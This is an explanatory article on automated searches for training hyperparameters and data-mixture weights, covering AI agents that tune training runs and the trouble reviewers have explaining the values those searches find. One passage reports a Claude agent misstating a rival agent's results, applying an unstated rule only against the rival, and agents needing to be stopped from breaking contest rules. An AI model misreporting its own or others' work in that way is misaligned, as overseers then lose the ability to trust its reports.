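# Searched hyperparameters and learned data-mixture weights: readable training settings without stated reasons

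## What are searched settings, and what is missing from the file?

A searched setting is a number that controls how an AI model is trained, and that an automated procedure picked because it scored well. It might be the size of the steps in which the model learns, or the share of the training text that is computer code. Anyone can open the settings file, read the number and find where the program uses it. But often nobody can say why the number is 0.6127 and not 0.55, except that 0.6127 scored better.

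### How a training run works

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the function. A training program sets the weights by feeding the model a batch of text, measuring how badly the model predicted it, calculating which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moving each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times.

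A hyperparameter is a value that people or programs set outside the training loop and that controls how the loop runs. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents improve training methods, defines it as a number the training algorithm takes as given. By this definition, replacing 0.001 with 0.002 changes a hyperparameter, while rewriting the update formula changes the algorithm.

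The best-known hyperparameter is the learning rate, usually written η, which scales each step. If *g* is the gradient (the list of slopes that shows how the error responds to each weight), the simplest update is

w ← w − η·g

A learning rate that is too high makes the weights overshoot and can cause training to diverge, while one that is too low wastes computing time. Most runs therefore vary the rate during training, following a rule called the learning-rate schedule. One common schedule raises the rate in a straight line during a warmup period and then lowers it along half a cosine wave.

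Programs seldom use the bare formula above. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the part of the program that turns gradients into updates), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g  
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

It then moves the weight by roughly η·m/√v. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how far back the averages reach, which is about ten steps at 0.9 and about twenty at 0.95.

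Training text comes from several domains, which are sources or topics such as web pages, code and books. The domain weights, also called the data mixture, are the shares of text drawn from each domain, and they sum to one. They are set outside the training loop, like the learning rate, and are not model weights despite the name.

Developers usually compare two settings by training a model with each and measuring the validation loss, which is the average error on text kept out of training. For a language model, the error on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the validation loss. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent, on average, to guessing among 16 equally likely tokens.

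The choice between loss and perplexity affects how large an improvement looks, and it can change the data shares that a search returns. In one task that Chi and colleagues set, perplexity fell from 53.4 to 16.2, which is 71% of the way to the perfect value of 1. The same improvement measured in loss is a fall from 3.98 to 2.79, or 30% of the way to zero. The two measures agree on which model is better on a single body of text, but their averages over several domains can disagree. Suppose one mixture gives losses of 2 and 4 on two domains, and another gives 3 and 3.1. The first has the lower average loss (3 against 3.05), but the second has the lower average perplexity (about 21 against 31).

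### Three questions for each line

Here is a short settings file of the kind a training program reads when it starts:

```
optimizer:
  name: adam
  beta1: 0.9
  beta2: 0.95
learning_rate:
  peak: 0.001
  warmup_steps: 2000
  total_steps: 200000
  decay: cosine
  final_fraction: 0.1
domain_weights:
  web: 0.6127
  code: 0.1482
  books: 0.0931
  papers: 0.0874
  encyclopedia: 0.0586
```

The Adam constants, peak learning rate, cosine shape and step counts match the settings for models of 240 million and 1 billion weights in *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a study of how skills carry over from pretraining to fine-tuning. The final fraction and the domain weights are invented.

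For any line in the file, a reviewer can ask what the value is, what the program does with it, and why that value was used instead of another.

The file gives the value of each setting. To see what a setting does, the reviewer has to find where the code uses it, which is usually easy. The schedule code multiplies the peak learning rate by the fraction of warmup completed, so the rate is 0.0005 at step 1,000. After step 2,000 the rate follows a cosine decay, and halfway through the decay, at step 101,000, it is 0.00055. The data loader draws each sequence from the web with probability 0.6127, or about 157 sequences in a batch of 256, the size used in *The Magic Correlations*. At 4,096 tokens a sequence, the whole run reads about 210 billion tokens, so shifting one percentage point from web to code would replace about 2.1 billion web tokens with code.

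Neither place has an answer to the third question. The program would also run without error if the web share were 0.55. Somebody may have left a comment such as "best of sweep" beside the line, but that names the procedure and doesn't explain the choice.

Engineers can often give part of the reason for a setting. For example, they know that a run needs a warmup because early gradients are erratic and Adam's averages have little history behind them. That explains a warmup of some hundreds or thousands of steps, but not why it is 2,000 steps rather than 1,500. Sometimes the full reason is written down. *The Magic Correlations* varies the source of web text and the proportion of code independently across nine data mixtures, to separate the effect of data quality from the effect of composition. A reader could not learn that purpose from the settings alone.

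A setting is *readable* if a person can see its value and find where the program uses it. It is *explained* if someone can say why that value was chosen over others, beyond the fact that it scored best. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that take part in their own improvement, draws a similar distinction. It uses "transparency" for opening sources, operations and changes to inspection, and "interpretability" and "explainability" for what helps people understand a system. A settings file is among the most transparent things in machine learning, so it is a good example of how little people can learn from transparency alone.

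### Where a number can come from

How far anyone can get with the third question depends mostly on the number's origin.

A few values follow from theory. Take a function *f* whose gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. One step of gradient descent then obeys

f(x − η·g) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)·‖g‖²

and the guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/L. Someone who asks "why 1/L?" can have the inequality for an answer. It even covers the values nobody chose: from 2/L upwards the guarantee is gone. Unfortunately nobody knows a useful *L* for a large neural network in advance, so in practice theory rarely fixes the number outright.

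Far more values come from convention. Most deep-learning libraries ship Adam with β₁ set to 0.9, and many teams never change it. The usual default for β₂ is 0.999, but language-model developers often use 0.95, which is now a convention too. Copying these values is fairly reasonable, since a value that has been used in thousands of runs is unlikely to be disastrous. But any original reason for choosing it concerned someone else's model and data.

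Researchers also tune settings by hand. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Before handing the problem to AI agents, two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. People who tune by hand can give an informal account of their choices, such as that training diverged at one learning rate, was slow at another, and looked fine at a third when the deadline was close. The account may be thin or mistaken, but a reviewer can ask them about it.

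In an automated search, a program chooses the value instead of a person. It generates candidates, scores them and keeps those that score best. The candidates can come from a grid, random sampling or another AI model, as in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes settings for at most 30 trials per search. The final value need not be one of the candidates. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), for example, averages the top-ranked mixtures to get the final data shares. People still choose the range, the scoring rule and the budget, and can give reasons for those choices, but the score may be the only reason they can give for the resulting value.

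A setting's value is a poor guide to its origin. A long decimal like 0.6127 suggests a search, but it could equally be one source's share of the available text. A round 0.001 looks like a human choice, but it may be the best value found in a search over round numbers. Most real files mix settings of all four origins without labeling them.

### Why the question arises now

People have tuned hyperparameters by machine for many years without much worry about review, but who does the tuning has changed. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a prototype index of how much of the company's research and development its model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main result, that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February.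 "Led" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. The figure is Anthropic's estimate of its own work, based on internal records such as Slack messages, so its exact size deserves some caution.

A person can also steer and approve work at this level without understanding it, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

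When AI agents are free to choose what to change about training, much of what they change may well be settings. Chi and colleagues gave agents ten research programs and asked for better training algorithms. Of the 263 submissions that changed something, 141 left the learning procedure as it was and adjusted things like running budgets, model capacity and hyperparameters. That group is broader than hyperparameters and leaves out changes to the training data, so the count doesn't measure how often agents alter domain weights.

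One way to keep such work open to review is to require output that people can read. Google DeepMind (2025) described the practical benefits. Its AlphaEvolve system, which writes and improves programs automatically, found a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centers. The company said that because the rule was human-readable code, people could interpret it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. Wen and colleagues come closest to making a safety argument for readable output. Their agents' ideas were still understandable, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results, and they suggest training agents for legibility as a remedy.

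*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes an attempt to enforce the requirement. One agent writes a neural network's weights directly into a program file, with ordinary training forbidden, and a second agent judges after each round whether a human could interpret the changes. Having few weights helps, but a person must be able to understand the network's structure, not just read the numbers.

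Searched settings have trouble meeting that stricter standard. *ResearchEVO* (2026) describes another AlphaEvolve result, a faster method for multiplying matrices, as a set of coefficients whose optimality no human can explain. It also dismisses the data-center scheduling work as a black box, which contradicts Google DeepMind, though the paper is promoting a rival system. They disagree partly because Google DeepMind means that people can read the result, while *ResearchEVO* means that people cannot say why it is good. Anyone can at least prove that the matrix method gives the right product by multiplying out the coefficients, whereas a web share of 0.6127 has no right answer to check it against.

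Mathematicians who use AI face a similar problem. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) warns that a machine-discovered algorithm may first appear as a dense matrix of step sizes, and it asks researchers to find the form that a human can most easily implement, interpret and analyze. That advice is sound when a simpler form exists, but there may not be one for five domain weights.

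Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test people's understanding rather than the output. The staff responsible for a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe or an added dataset, would have to explain it to independent auditors without AI help. They would need a thorough grasp of the design, implementation and process, but would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. A team that understood its search thoroughly could probably pass without knowing why the web share should be 0.6127.

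## How do search programs and AI agents choose training values?

Almost every automated search runs the same loop:

```
history = empty
while budget remains:
    values = propose(history)
    score = train_and_measure(values)
    add (values, score) to history
return the values with the best score
```

Search methods differ mostly in the `propose` line.

### Ways of proposing a value

In grid search, a person lists a few candidate values for each setting, and the program trains a model with every combination. Five candidates for each of three settings require 125 runs, and five for each of six require 15,625, so people rarely use a grid for more than a few settings at once. The results are useful to a reviewer because they include values near the best one. If 0.001 performed best, the reviewer can look up how much worse 0.0005 and 0.002 did.

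Random search draws each value from a range and ignores the results of earlier trials. It usually draws learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.001 to 0.01 gets as many draws as the range from 0.01 to 0.1. If 5% of the possible combinations are good enough, sixty draws will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, however many settings the program varies. If random search returns a web-data share of 0.6127, a random-number generator produced those digits, and the scores may be too noisy to distinguish 0.6127 from 0.61.

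Bayesian optimization uses the history. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, describe the standard version. After each trial the program fits a surrogate, which is a cheap statistical model that predicts the score at any point *x* in the range. For each *x* the surrogate gives a mean prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). An acquisition function *a* combines them into an estimate of how useful a trial at *x* would be, and the program runs the trial where that estimate is highest:

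x_next = argmax a(x)

One common choice, when higher scores are better, is a(x) = μ(x) + κ·σ(x), where μ(x) is the surrogate's predicted score, σ(x) is its uncertainty, and κ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.70 ± 0.01 for learning rate A and 0.68 ± 0.03 for learning rate B. With κ = 2, A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.74, so the program tries B even though A has the better prediction. A reviewer could see from this that the program tried B because the earlier trials left B's score more uncertain, but if B goes on to win, the calculation doesn't explain why B trains a good model.

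Population-based training runs many models at once. The program periodically drops the weak ones, copies the strong ones along with their weights, and slightly changes the copies' settings. The surviving model has therefore been trained with a sequence of learning rates that nobody proposed as a whole. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* that a schedule found during a run may work well only for that run, with its particular starting weights. A team that copied it into the settings file for a new run might not get the same benefit.

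### A search over learning-rate schedules

Naganuma and colleagues wanted to know what shape a learning-rate schedule should have. Their study is unusually informative about searched settings because they ran a very large search and then checked how well it had worked. They write a schedule as

s(t) = α·φ(t/T)

where *s(t)* is the learning rate at step *t*, *T* is the total number of steps, α is the base learning rate, and φ is the shape, a function whose values lie between 0 and 1. In the sample settings file above, α is 0.001 and *T* is 200,000. The shape φ rises to 1 over the first 1% of training and then follows a cosine down to 0.1.

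No program can search every possible shape, so the team defined eight families, each with a few adjustable parameters. The constant family warms up and then stays flat. The cosine family warms up and then decays along

φ = (cos(πf) + 1)/2

where *f* is the fraction of the decay completed. A generalized version raises this expression to a power *p*. Halfway through the decay, the plain cosine is at 0.5, while the version with p = 2 is already down to 0.25. Two other families use published decay curves (an inverse square root and a formula known as REX), and two more draw the decay through a pair of movable points, with either straight lines or a smooth curve. All seven of these families have a linear warmup. The eighth, which the team calls "smooth non-monotonic", has seven parameters and doesn't force the schedule to include a warmup or a decay at all.

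The score for a shape with parameters θ and base learning rate α is

J(θ, α) = median over r of [ min over t ≤ T of L(θ, α, t, r) ]

Here *L* is the training loss after *t* steps, and *r* is the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The program takes the lowest loss in each run, and then the median over runs with different seeds, so a schedule can't win through one lucky run. It looks for the shape that does best at its own best learning rate:

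θ* = argmin over θ of [ min over α of J(θ, α) ]

This score uses training loss, so it measures how fast a schedule reduces error on the training data. When the team selected schedules by their results on held-out data instead, the findings were similar, although the schedules selected for the image model had smaller learning rates.

The team chose small models that needed little compute: an image classifier trained for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a language model with 8 million weights trained for 1,600 steps on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. These runs were too short for the models to finish learning. With enough steps, most reasonable schedules reach about the same loss, so longer runs would not have shown which schedules were better.

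For CIFAR-10, the program drew 3,600 random shapes per family and trained each one at 16 base learning rates with 10 seeds, or 576,000 runs per family. Including the follow-up experiments, there were more than ten million runs on CIFAR-10 and more than a million on WikiText-103. Naganuma and colleagues give the range of base learning rates as 0.0001 to 0.1 in their main text but 0.001 to 0.1 in an appendix, so a reader would have to check their published code to learn which range the program searched.

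After the search, they retrained the 100 best CIFAR-10 schedules with 100 seeds each and ranked them again, because a preliminary test had shown that rankings depended heavily on the seeds. In that test, they made a reference list of the top 100 schedules using 100 seeds, then tried to reproduce it with fewer. Ranking with one seed missed 41 of the 100 schedules, ranking with ten missed 25, and even ranking with a fresh set of 100 seeds missed 17. Many searches score each candidate only once, so repeating them with different seeds could easily produce different winners.

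### What the schedule search found

On both neural networks, the best schedules spent between 10% and 30% of training on warmup and nearly all the rest on decay. For most families, this is partly because the team built in a warmup and, except in the constant family, a decay. The team also capped the warmup in those families at 25% of training. The smooth non-monotonic family is better evidence because it had no such constraints, and random search still arrived at schedules with a warmup and a decay.

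The popular cosine schedule did worse than the best of the more flexible families. Its median training error on CIFAR-10 was 9.2%, compared with 6.3% to 6.4% for those families. On WikiText-103 its perplexity was 27.2, compared with 26.6 to 26.7, though these results were noisy, partly because some runs with near-optimal schedules became unstable. Adding just the exponent *p* gave most of the improvement.

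Once a schedule has both a warmup and a decay, changing the base learning rate, α, affects the result far more than changing the schedule family. Naganuma and colleagues advise using any spare tuning budget on the base rate and retuning it for each new family, because a good schedule shape can look bad at the wrong rate.

They also ran the search on a problem with a known answer. For a certain kind of linear regression, they could calculate the average final loss directly from the schedule, so they could adjust all 1,000 learning rates one by one until the loss stopped falling. The optimal schedule has no warmup, holds a high rate for most of the run, and drops sharply at the end. The random search, with 3,600 shapes per family, found roughly this form, with very little warmup and a decay to nearly zero.

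At first, though, some of the schedules it returned seemed to beat the optimum, which shouldn't be possible. When the team reran them with 1,000 seeds, their average losses rose above the optimum's. A program that picks the best of 3,600 noisy scores will tend to pick one that is high partly by chance, so the score that led to a value being chosen usually overstates how good that value is.

The search also missed better schedules within its own range. It returned a smooth non-monotonic schedule with a loss 0.000085 above the optimum, but when the researchers fitted the same family directly to the known optimal schedule, they found one only 0.00002 above it. On CIFAR-10, they tried ten times as many random shapes from this family, 36,000 in all, and it still did worse than the other families. They could also improve its best schedule by changing one parameter at a time. For the two-point smooth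 curve, the same check found no improvement larger than the measurement error, so "near-optimal" is a fair description of that result.

The best schedule shape also depended on other settings. Changing Adam's β₁ and β₂ mostly made little difference to which shapes did well. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, made a large difference, and stronger weight decay favored schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer. On WikiText-103 with a weight decay of 0.01, the best schedule for that value reached a perplexity of 69, while the best schedule for zero weight decay reached 122. Longer runs also favored a gentler decay of the learning rate, but the warmup's share of training stayed about the same.

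The search gives quite solid evidence for using a warmup on these networks, since schedules without one did worse even when the program was free to leave it out. It gives much less support for the warmup's exact length, such as 20% of the run rather than 18%. It also doesn't show that the 1% warmup in the sample file is a mistake, because that run is more than a hundred times longer than any in the study.

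### Agents that edit the training script

The programs described so far can change only the numbers that a person has listed, but an AI agent can change anything in the training script. It reads the script and the results of earlier experiments, writes a new version, trains a model and keeps the change if the score improves. It can also describe each change in words, which gives every trial something like a reason.

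The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

Karpathy's own record is in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how quickly people can train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The entry for March 9, 2026 attributes all the improvements in that version to autoresearch, which worked on a 12-layer model. The improvements carried over to a 24-layer model and reduced training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

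The entry also describes a change Karpathy made himself. He lowered the amount of training data per model weight from 9.5 tokens to 8.7, which shortened the run by about 8%. The agent's changes made this possible because the model now learned more from the same data. Karpathy stopped at 8.7 because the validation loss was already only slightly below the previous version's. A value of 8.6 would probably have worked too, but he didn't think such a small difference was worth pursuing. This short explanation gives the constraint, the margin and the reason for stopping, which is more than a search program normally provides.

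The leaderboard also shows how noisy the test is. For the previous record, Karpathy ran the same command seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268, and only four passed the GPT-2 threshold of 0.2565. Partly for this reason, a better score isn't enough to get a change accepted. Maintainers also consider whether the change makes the code ugly or looks too esoteric, and the change has to be principled enough to work for models of other depths. This last requirement should keep out some numbers that suit only a single model, though it doesn't require anyone to explain a number.

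In a Hacker News discussion, Karpathy described a second round that went beyond tuning and cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in another public project, and it came back with a lot of tuning and some new model components, a few of which helped.

That other project is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set validation loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records set by March 2026. They cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate. Hyperparameter tuning counts as shallow on its scale. Shallow and moderate ideas produced roughly a 21-fold speedup of the total 31-fold, and recent human records look much the same. METR draws no conclusion about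 whether agents have shallower ideas than people, because it has only four cases and no information about failed attempts or computing costs.

In one of the four records, an agent called Station was raising the minimum learning rate when it discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting named `window_size`. People had missed the bug for months. Anyone who reviewed the settings file would have seen the setting's name and value and got a false idea of how the model trained.

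### The Prime Intellect speedrun

The fullest public account of agents choosing training settings is Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, about two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The rules fix the model, its architecture and the data, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other hyperparameters.

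The agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the project's archive, the contest's reference optimizer needs 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225. People kept improving the record while the agents worked, reaching 2,990 by the last round. Claude finished at 2,930 steps, 60 (2%) fewer than the best human record, and Codex finished at 2,950.

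Most of the ideas in the winning recipe came from other contestants. In one round, Prime Intellect required each idea to pass a novelty check before the agents tested it, and none of the ideas that passed improved on the baseline. The company concludes that the agents were very good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. Much of the agents' contribution was therefore choosing hyperparameter values.

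Some of those numbers are hard to interpret. Claude's final recipe has a learning rate of 0.0375 for its main optimizer, a weight decay of 0.025, and a "u/w floor" of 0.3825, apparently a lower limit on the size of an update relative to the weights it changes. The write-up includes no reason for choosing 0.3825. Codex's final recipe has the same floor, but by then both agents were working from each other's earlier results and from the same public code. One may have copied the value from the other, or both from a third party, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

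The recipe also sets the schedule length to 3,050 steps, although the model reaches the target at around 2,920. The contest stops counting once the loss crosses the target, so the learning rate never finishes decaying. Someone who read the file without knowing the contest's rules would probably assume training lasts 3,050 steps. Prime Intellect notes that this mismatch affects other schedule settings too, including the decay exponent.

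A searched setting can be harmful without anyone noticing. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing them. When Prime Intellect had them remove parts one at a time and measure the effect, they found that some were slowing training. For Claude's final recipe, removing these parts and retuning some of the remaining values cut about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human record. Before that check, a reviewer who asked what one of these parts was for could have received a sensible explanation, even though the part was slowing training.

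The agents also didn't always retune the learning rate when they tested a new optimizer, a mistake Naganuma and colleagues warn about, and so they abandoned methods that might have worked. Prime Intellect names Shampoo and SOAP, two related optimizers, as an example from the first round. Claude's record-setting recipe in the last round uses SOAP for part of the model. Codex similarly tended to stop runs before the learning rate had come down, although much of the improvement comes as it falls.

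Prime Intellect published the agents' written notes together with the run logs. Codex constantly read and updated its notes, which made its work easier to audit but also seemed to keep it returning to the same few settings. Claude wrote less and repeatedly reported that it had run out of options, despite instructions to keep going. It once sat idle for two and a half hours until a person told it to continue. People stepped in about 100 times in total, mostly to check on progress, but also to stop the agents from breaking the contest's rules or focusing too much on one method.

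Some of what the agents reported was wrong. Claude claimed that Codex had never repeated its novelty-round experiments with different seeds, but Codex had done so under file names that Claude hadn't looked for. In a few cases Claude also reported Codex's results as worse than they were. A Claude-based monitoring agent listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had a run at 2,949. The agent had left that run out because Codex hadn't formally saved it to the project. Nobody had given the agent that rule, and it didn't apply it to Claude's own runs. Prime Intellect calls this part of its account "mostly vibe". These anecdotes show that an agent's summary of a search can get simple facts wrong even when the logs are correct, but there are too few of them to establish that Claude favors itself.

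### Do agents mostly tune?

The speedrun's rules let the agents change only the optimizer and its settings, so their reliance on tuning may be due more to the rules than to the agents themselves. When Chi and colleagues gave agents a freer choice, slightly more than half of the changes still did not alter the learning procedure.

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents can do more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. In Li's analysis, the choice of architecture accounts for 94% of the variation in scores, and hyperparameters within an architecture account for 6%. On a second dataset, architecture accounts for 75%.

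These percentages depend on the candidates, which included some architectures that were very bad at the task. The worse the alternatives are, the larger the share that architecture explains. When the architecture is fixed, as in the work of Naganuma and colleagues, the learning rate can easily decide the outcome. Li also reports inconsistent scores, with a best result of 0.9245 in one table and results above 0.98 in another. The more useful finding may be that much of the campaign's progress came from fixing four bugs in the experimental system.

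A well-tuned starting point makes it easier to see whether an agent can do more than tune, because an agent that starts from poorly tuned settings can make large gains just by correcting them. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tests its agents on the same step-counting speedrun and starts them from the contest's official optimizer, which is already well tuned. Simple sweeps should gain little from there, so a large improvement would suggest a better method.

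### Agents against ordinary search programs

If agents are mostly tuning, a conventional search program might do the job just as well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one chip, and the team ran each search with three seeds. Each trial lasted five minutes and was scored by validation loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Karpathy's starting settings scored about 0.991.

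Most of the methods chose values for the same 14 hyperparameters. A script found these by collecting the constants that Karpathy had written in capital letters, but people set the range for each. One agent could rewrite the whole training script instead.

The four classical methods were random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) estimates where good and bad trials fall and proposes values from the good regions. SMAC is a form of Bayesian optimization that uses a collection of decision trees to predict results. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution toward the best ones. LLAMBO, which appears in two versions, uses a language model to predict how untested settings will perform. Centaur, the team's own hybrid, runs the search with CMA-ES, but on 30% of trials a language model receives the internal state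 of CMA-ES and can replace its proposal.

| Method | Best score, mean ± spread over seeds | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
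| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original version, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent choosing the 14 values, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

When every method had to choose values for the same 14 settings, the classical methods other than random search clearly beat the language models working alone. The agent that chose the 14 values hardly improved on the starting point, because it kept proposing small variations on what it had already tried. LLAMBO had the opposite problem. It was given the results of earlier trials, yet it proposed models too large for the chip's memory about as often as random search did. But these language models were fairly small, and the team had switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so the result may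 not hold for stronger models.

In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, an agent editing code with Claude Opus 4.6 is more fairly described as tied with TPE, a classical method. The agent trails TPE by 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between seeds, and three seeds per method are too few to separate them. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that the agent falls short of the best classical methods even with this model. A reviewer would still find TPE's output easier to deal with, since it is 14 numbers within known ranges, while the agent may have changed anything in the script.

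Luck in the search had a large effect. With the same program, ranges and budget, the best CMA-ES search ended at 0.9741 and the worst at 0.9829. The difference of 0.0088 is more than half of TPE's total improvement over Karpathy's settings. A team that ran CMA-ES once could not have known whether its search was lucky or unlucky.

The hybrid shows most clearly how a language model changes a search. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, a learning rate of 0.208 for one group of weights, and full-context attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, raised the learning rate to 0.3, and limited attention in every layer to nearby text. The revised settings were the best found up to that point.

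Some of these changes make sense because chips handle powers of two efficiently and short-range attention saves memory. The rounding also makes the final file look hand-tuned. But four things changed at once, so we can't tell from the better score which of them helped.

It is not clear how much the language model's proposals contributed. In the search that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, the model proposed 32% of the trials but only 25% of those that set a new best result, so its proposals were slightly less likely to do so than those from CMA-ES. The hybrid's average results are still better than those of CMA-ES alone and, with the Qwen models, much more consistent, perhaps because an occasional well-informed suggestion moves the search out of a poor region. When the larger Qwen model proposed 80% of the trials, the results were worse than those of CMA-ES alone.

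In July 2026, Brunzema and colleagues introduced Sara, a stronger agent with better tools. Sara uses a Bayesian optimizer and can request the surrogate's predictions, narrow the search range, change the acquisition function or overrule the optimizer's proposal. The team ran Sara on Claude Opus 4.8 and compared it with Ax, a well-tuned conventional optimizer, and with LLAMBO and Centaur, using ten seeds per method.

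Some of the tests were mathematical functions with no description, so the agent had no relevant background knowledge. Sara generally matched Ax on these, while LLAMBO and Centaur did much worse, sometimes worse than random sampling. The tests of real hyperparameter tuning came with a plain-language description of the training setup. Sara and LLAMBO started well on these, but they and Ax ended up with very similar scores. On this evidence, an agent's knowledge of machine learning mainly helps it find good settings sooner, and a conventional optimizer can also find them with enough trials.

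Brunzema and colleagues had to rename the parameters of the mathematical functions and shift their optima. Otherwise, Sara and LLAMBO could solve some of them on the first attempt, because the textbook versions are common in the models' training data. Real settings could pose the same problem. An agent that proposes 0.95 for β₂ may have worked it out from the trials or may be repeating a convention from thousands of public scripts, and readers might not be able to tell which from its explanation.

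Sara's instructions require it to state before each trial what it currently believes and what it should learn from the trial, partly so that people can audit the search later. A Bayesian optimizer produces no comparable statement. Prime Intellect's experience suggests checking such statements against the run logs and against results with the change removed.

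## How does a small proxy model produce data-mixture weights?

The searches described so far train a model for every value they try. That is practical when a trial takes five minutes, but training a large model takes weeks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the 32-billion-weight base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, so trying even ten data mixtures at full size would have taken more than a year on the same chips. Developers therefore search for domain weights with proxy models, small models that stand in for the large one (the target model).

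A survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, writes the problem as one optimization inside another. If *p* is the list of domain weights and θ is the model's weights, then

θ(p) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(x; θ)], with text x drawn from mixture p  
p* = argmin over p of L_val(θ(p))

The search trains a model on each candidate mixture *p* and picks the mixture whose trained model has the lowest validation loss. Each candidate needs its own training run, so using a small proxy model reduces the compute required. The result is useful only if mixtures that rank well for the small model also rank well for the large one.

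Some developers set the weights with a rule instead of a search. Proportional sampling gives each domain a share equal to its share of the available text. Temperature sampling raises each share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives small domains more weight. With T = 3.33, a common value for multilingual models, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.66 and 0.34. Anyone who knows the domain sizes and T can recompute the weights, so only the choice of T needs explaining. But according to Chen, Miao and colleagues, learned mixtures usually produce better models than these rules.

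### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small model's losses can be used to set the domain weights for a much larger model and speed up its training. The method first trains a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the dataset's default. It then trains a proxy model of the same size, adjusting the domain weights during training. Finally, it trains the large model on text sampled according to those weights.

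The program adjusts the weights according to the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss on a piece of text minus the reference model's loss on the same text. Xie explains in a blog post, also titled *DoReMi*, why the proxy's loss alone wouldn't work. Some text is unpredictable for any model, so a program that favored the domains with the highest loss would fill the mixture with noise. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 4.0 on chat logs and the reference model has 3.9, while on code they have 2.0 and 1.5. The chat logs have the higher loss, but their excess loss is only 0.1, so there is little left to learn from them. Code has an excess loss of 0.5, so it gets more weight.

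Xie and colleagues tested whether both parts of the subtraction matter. They ran the search once with only the proxy's loss and once with only the reference model's loss, favoring the easiest domains. Neither mixture beat the default on any of the 22 domains.

The proxy's training is a minimax problem:

min over θ, max over p of Σᵢ pᵢ·(proxy loss on domain i − reference loss on domain i)

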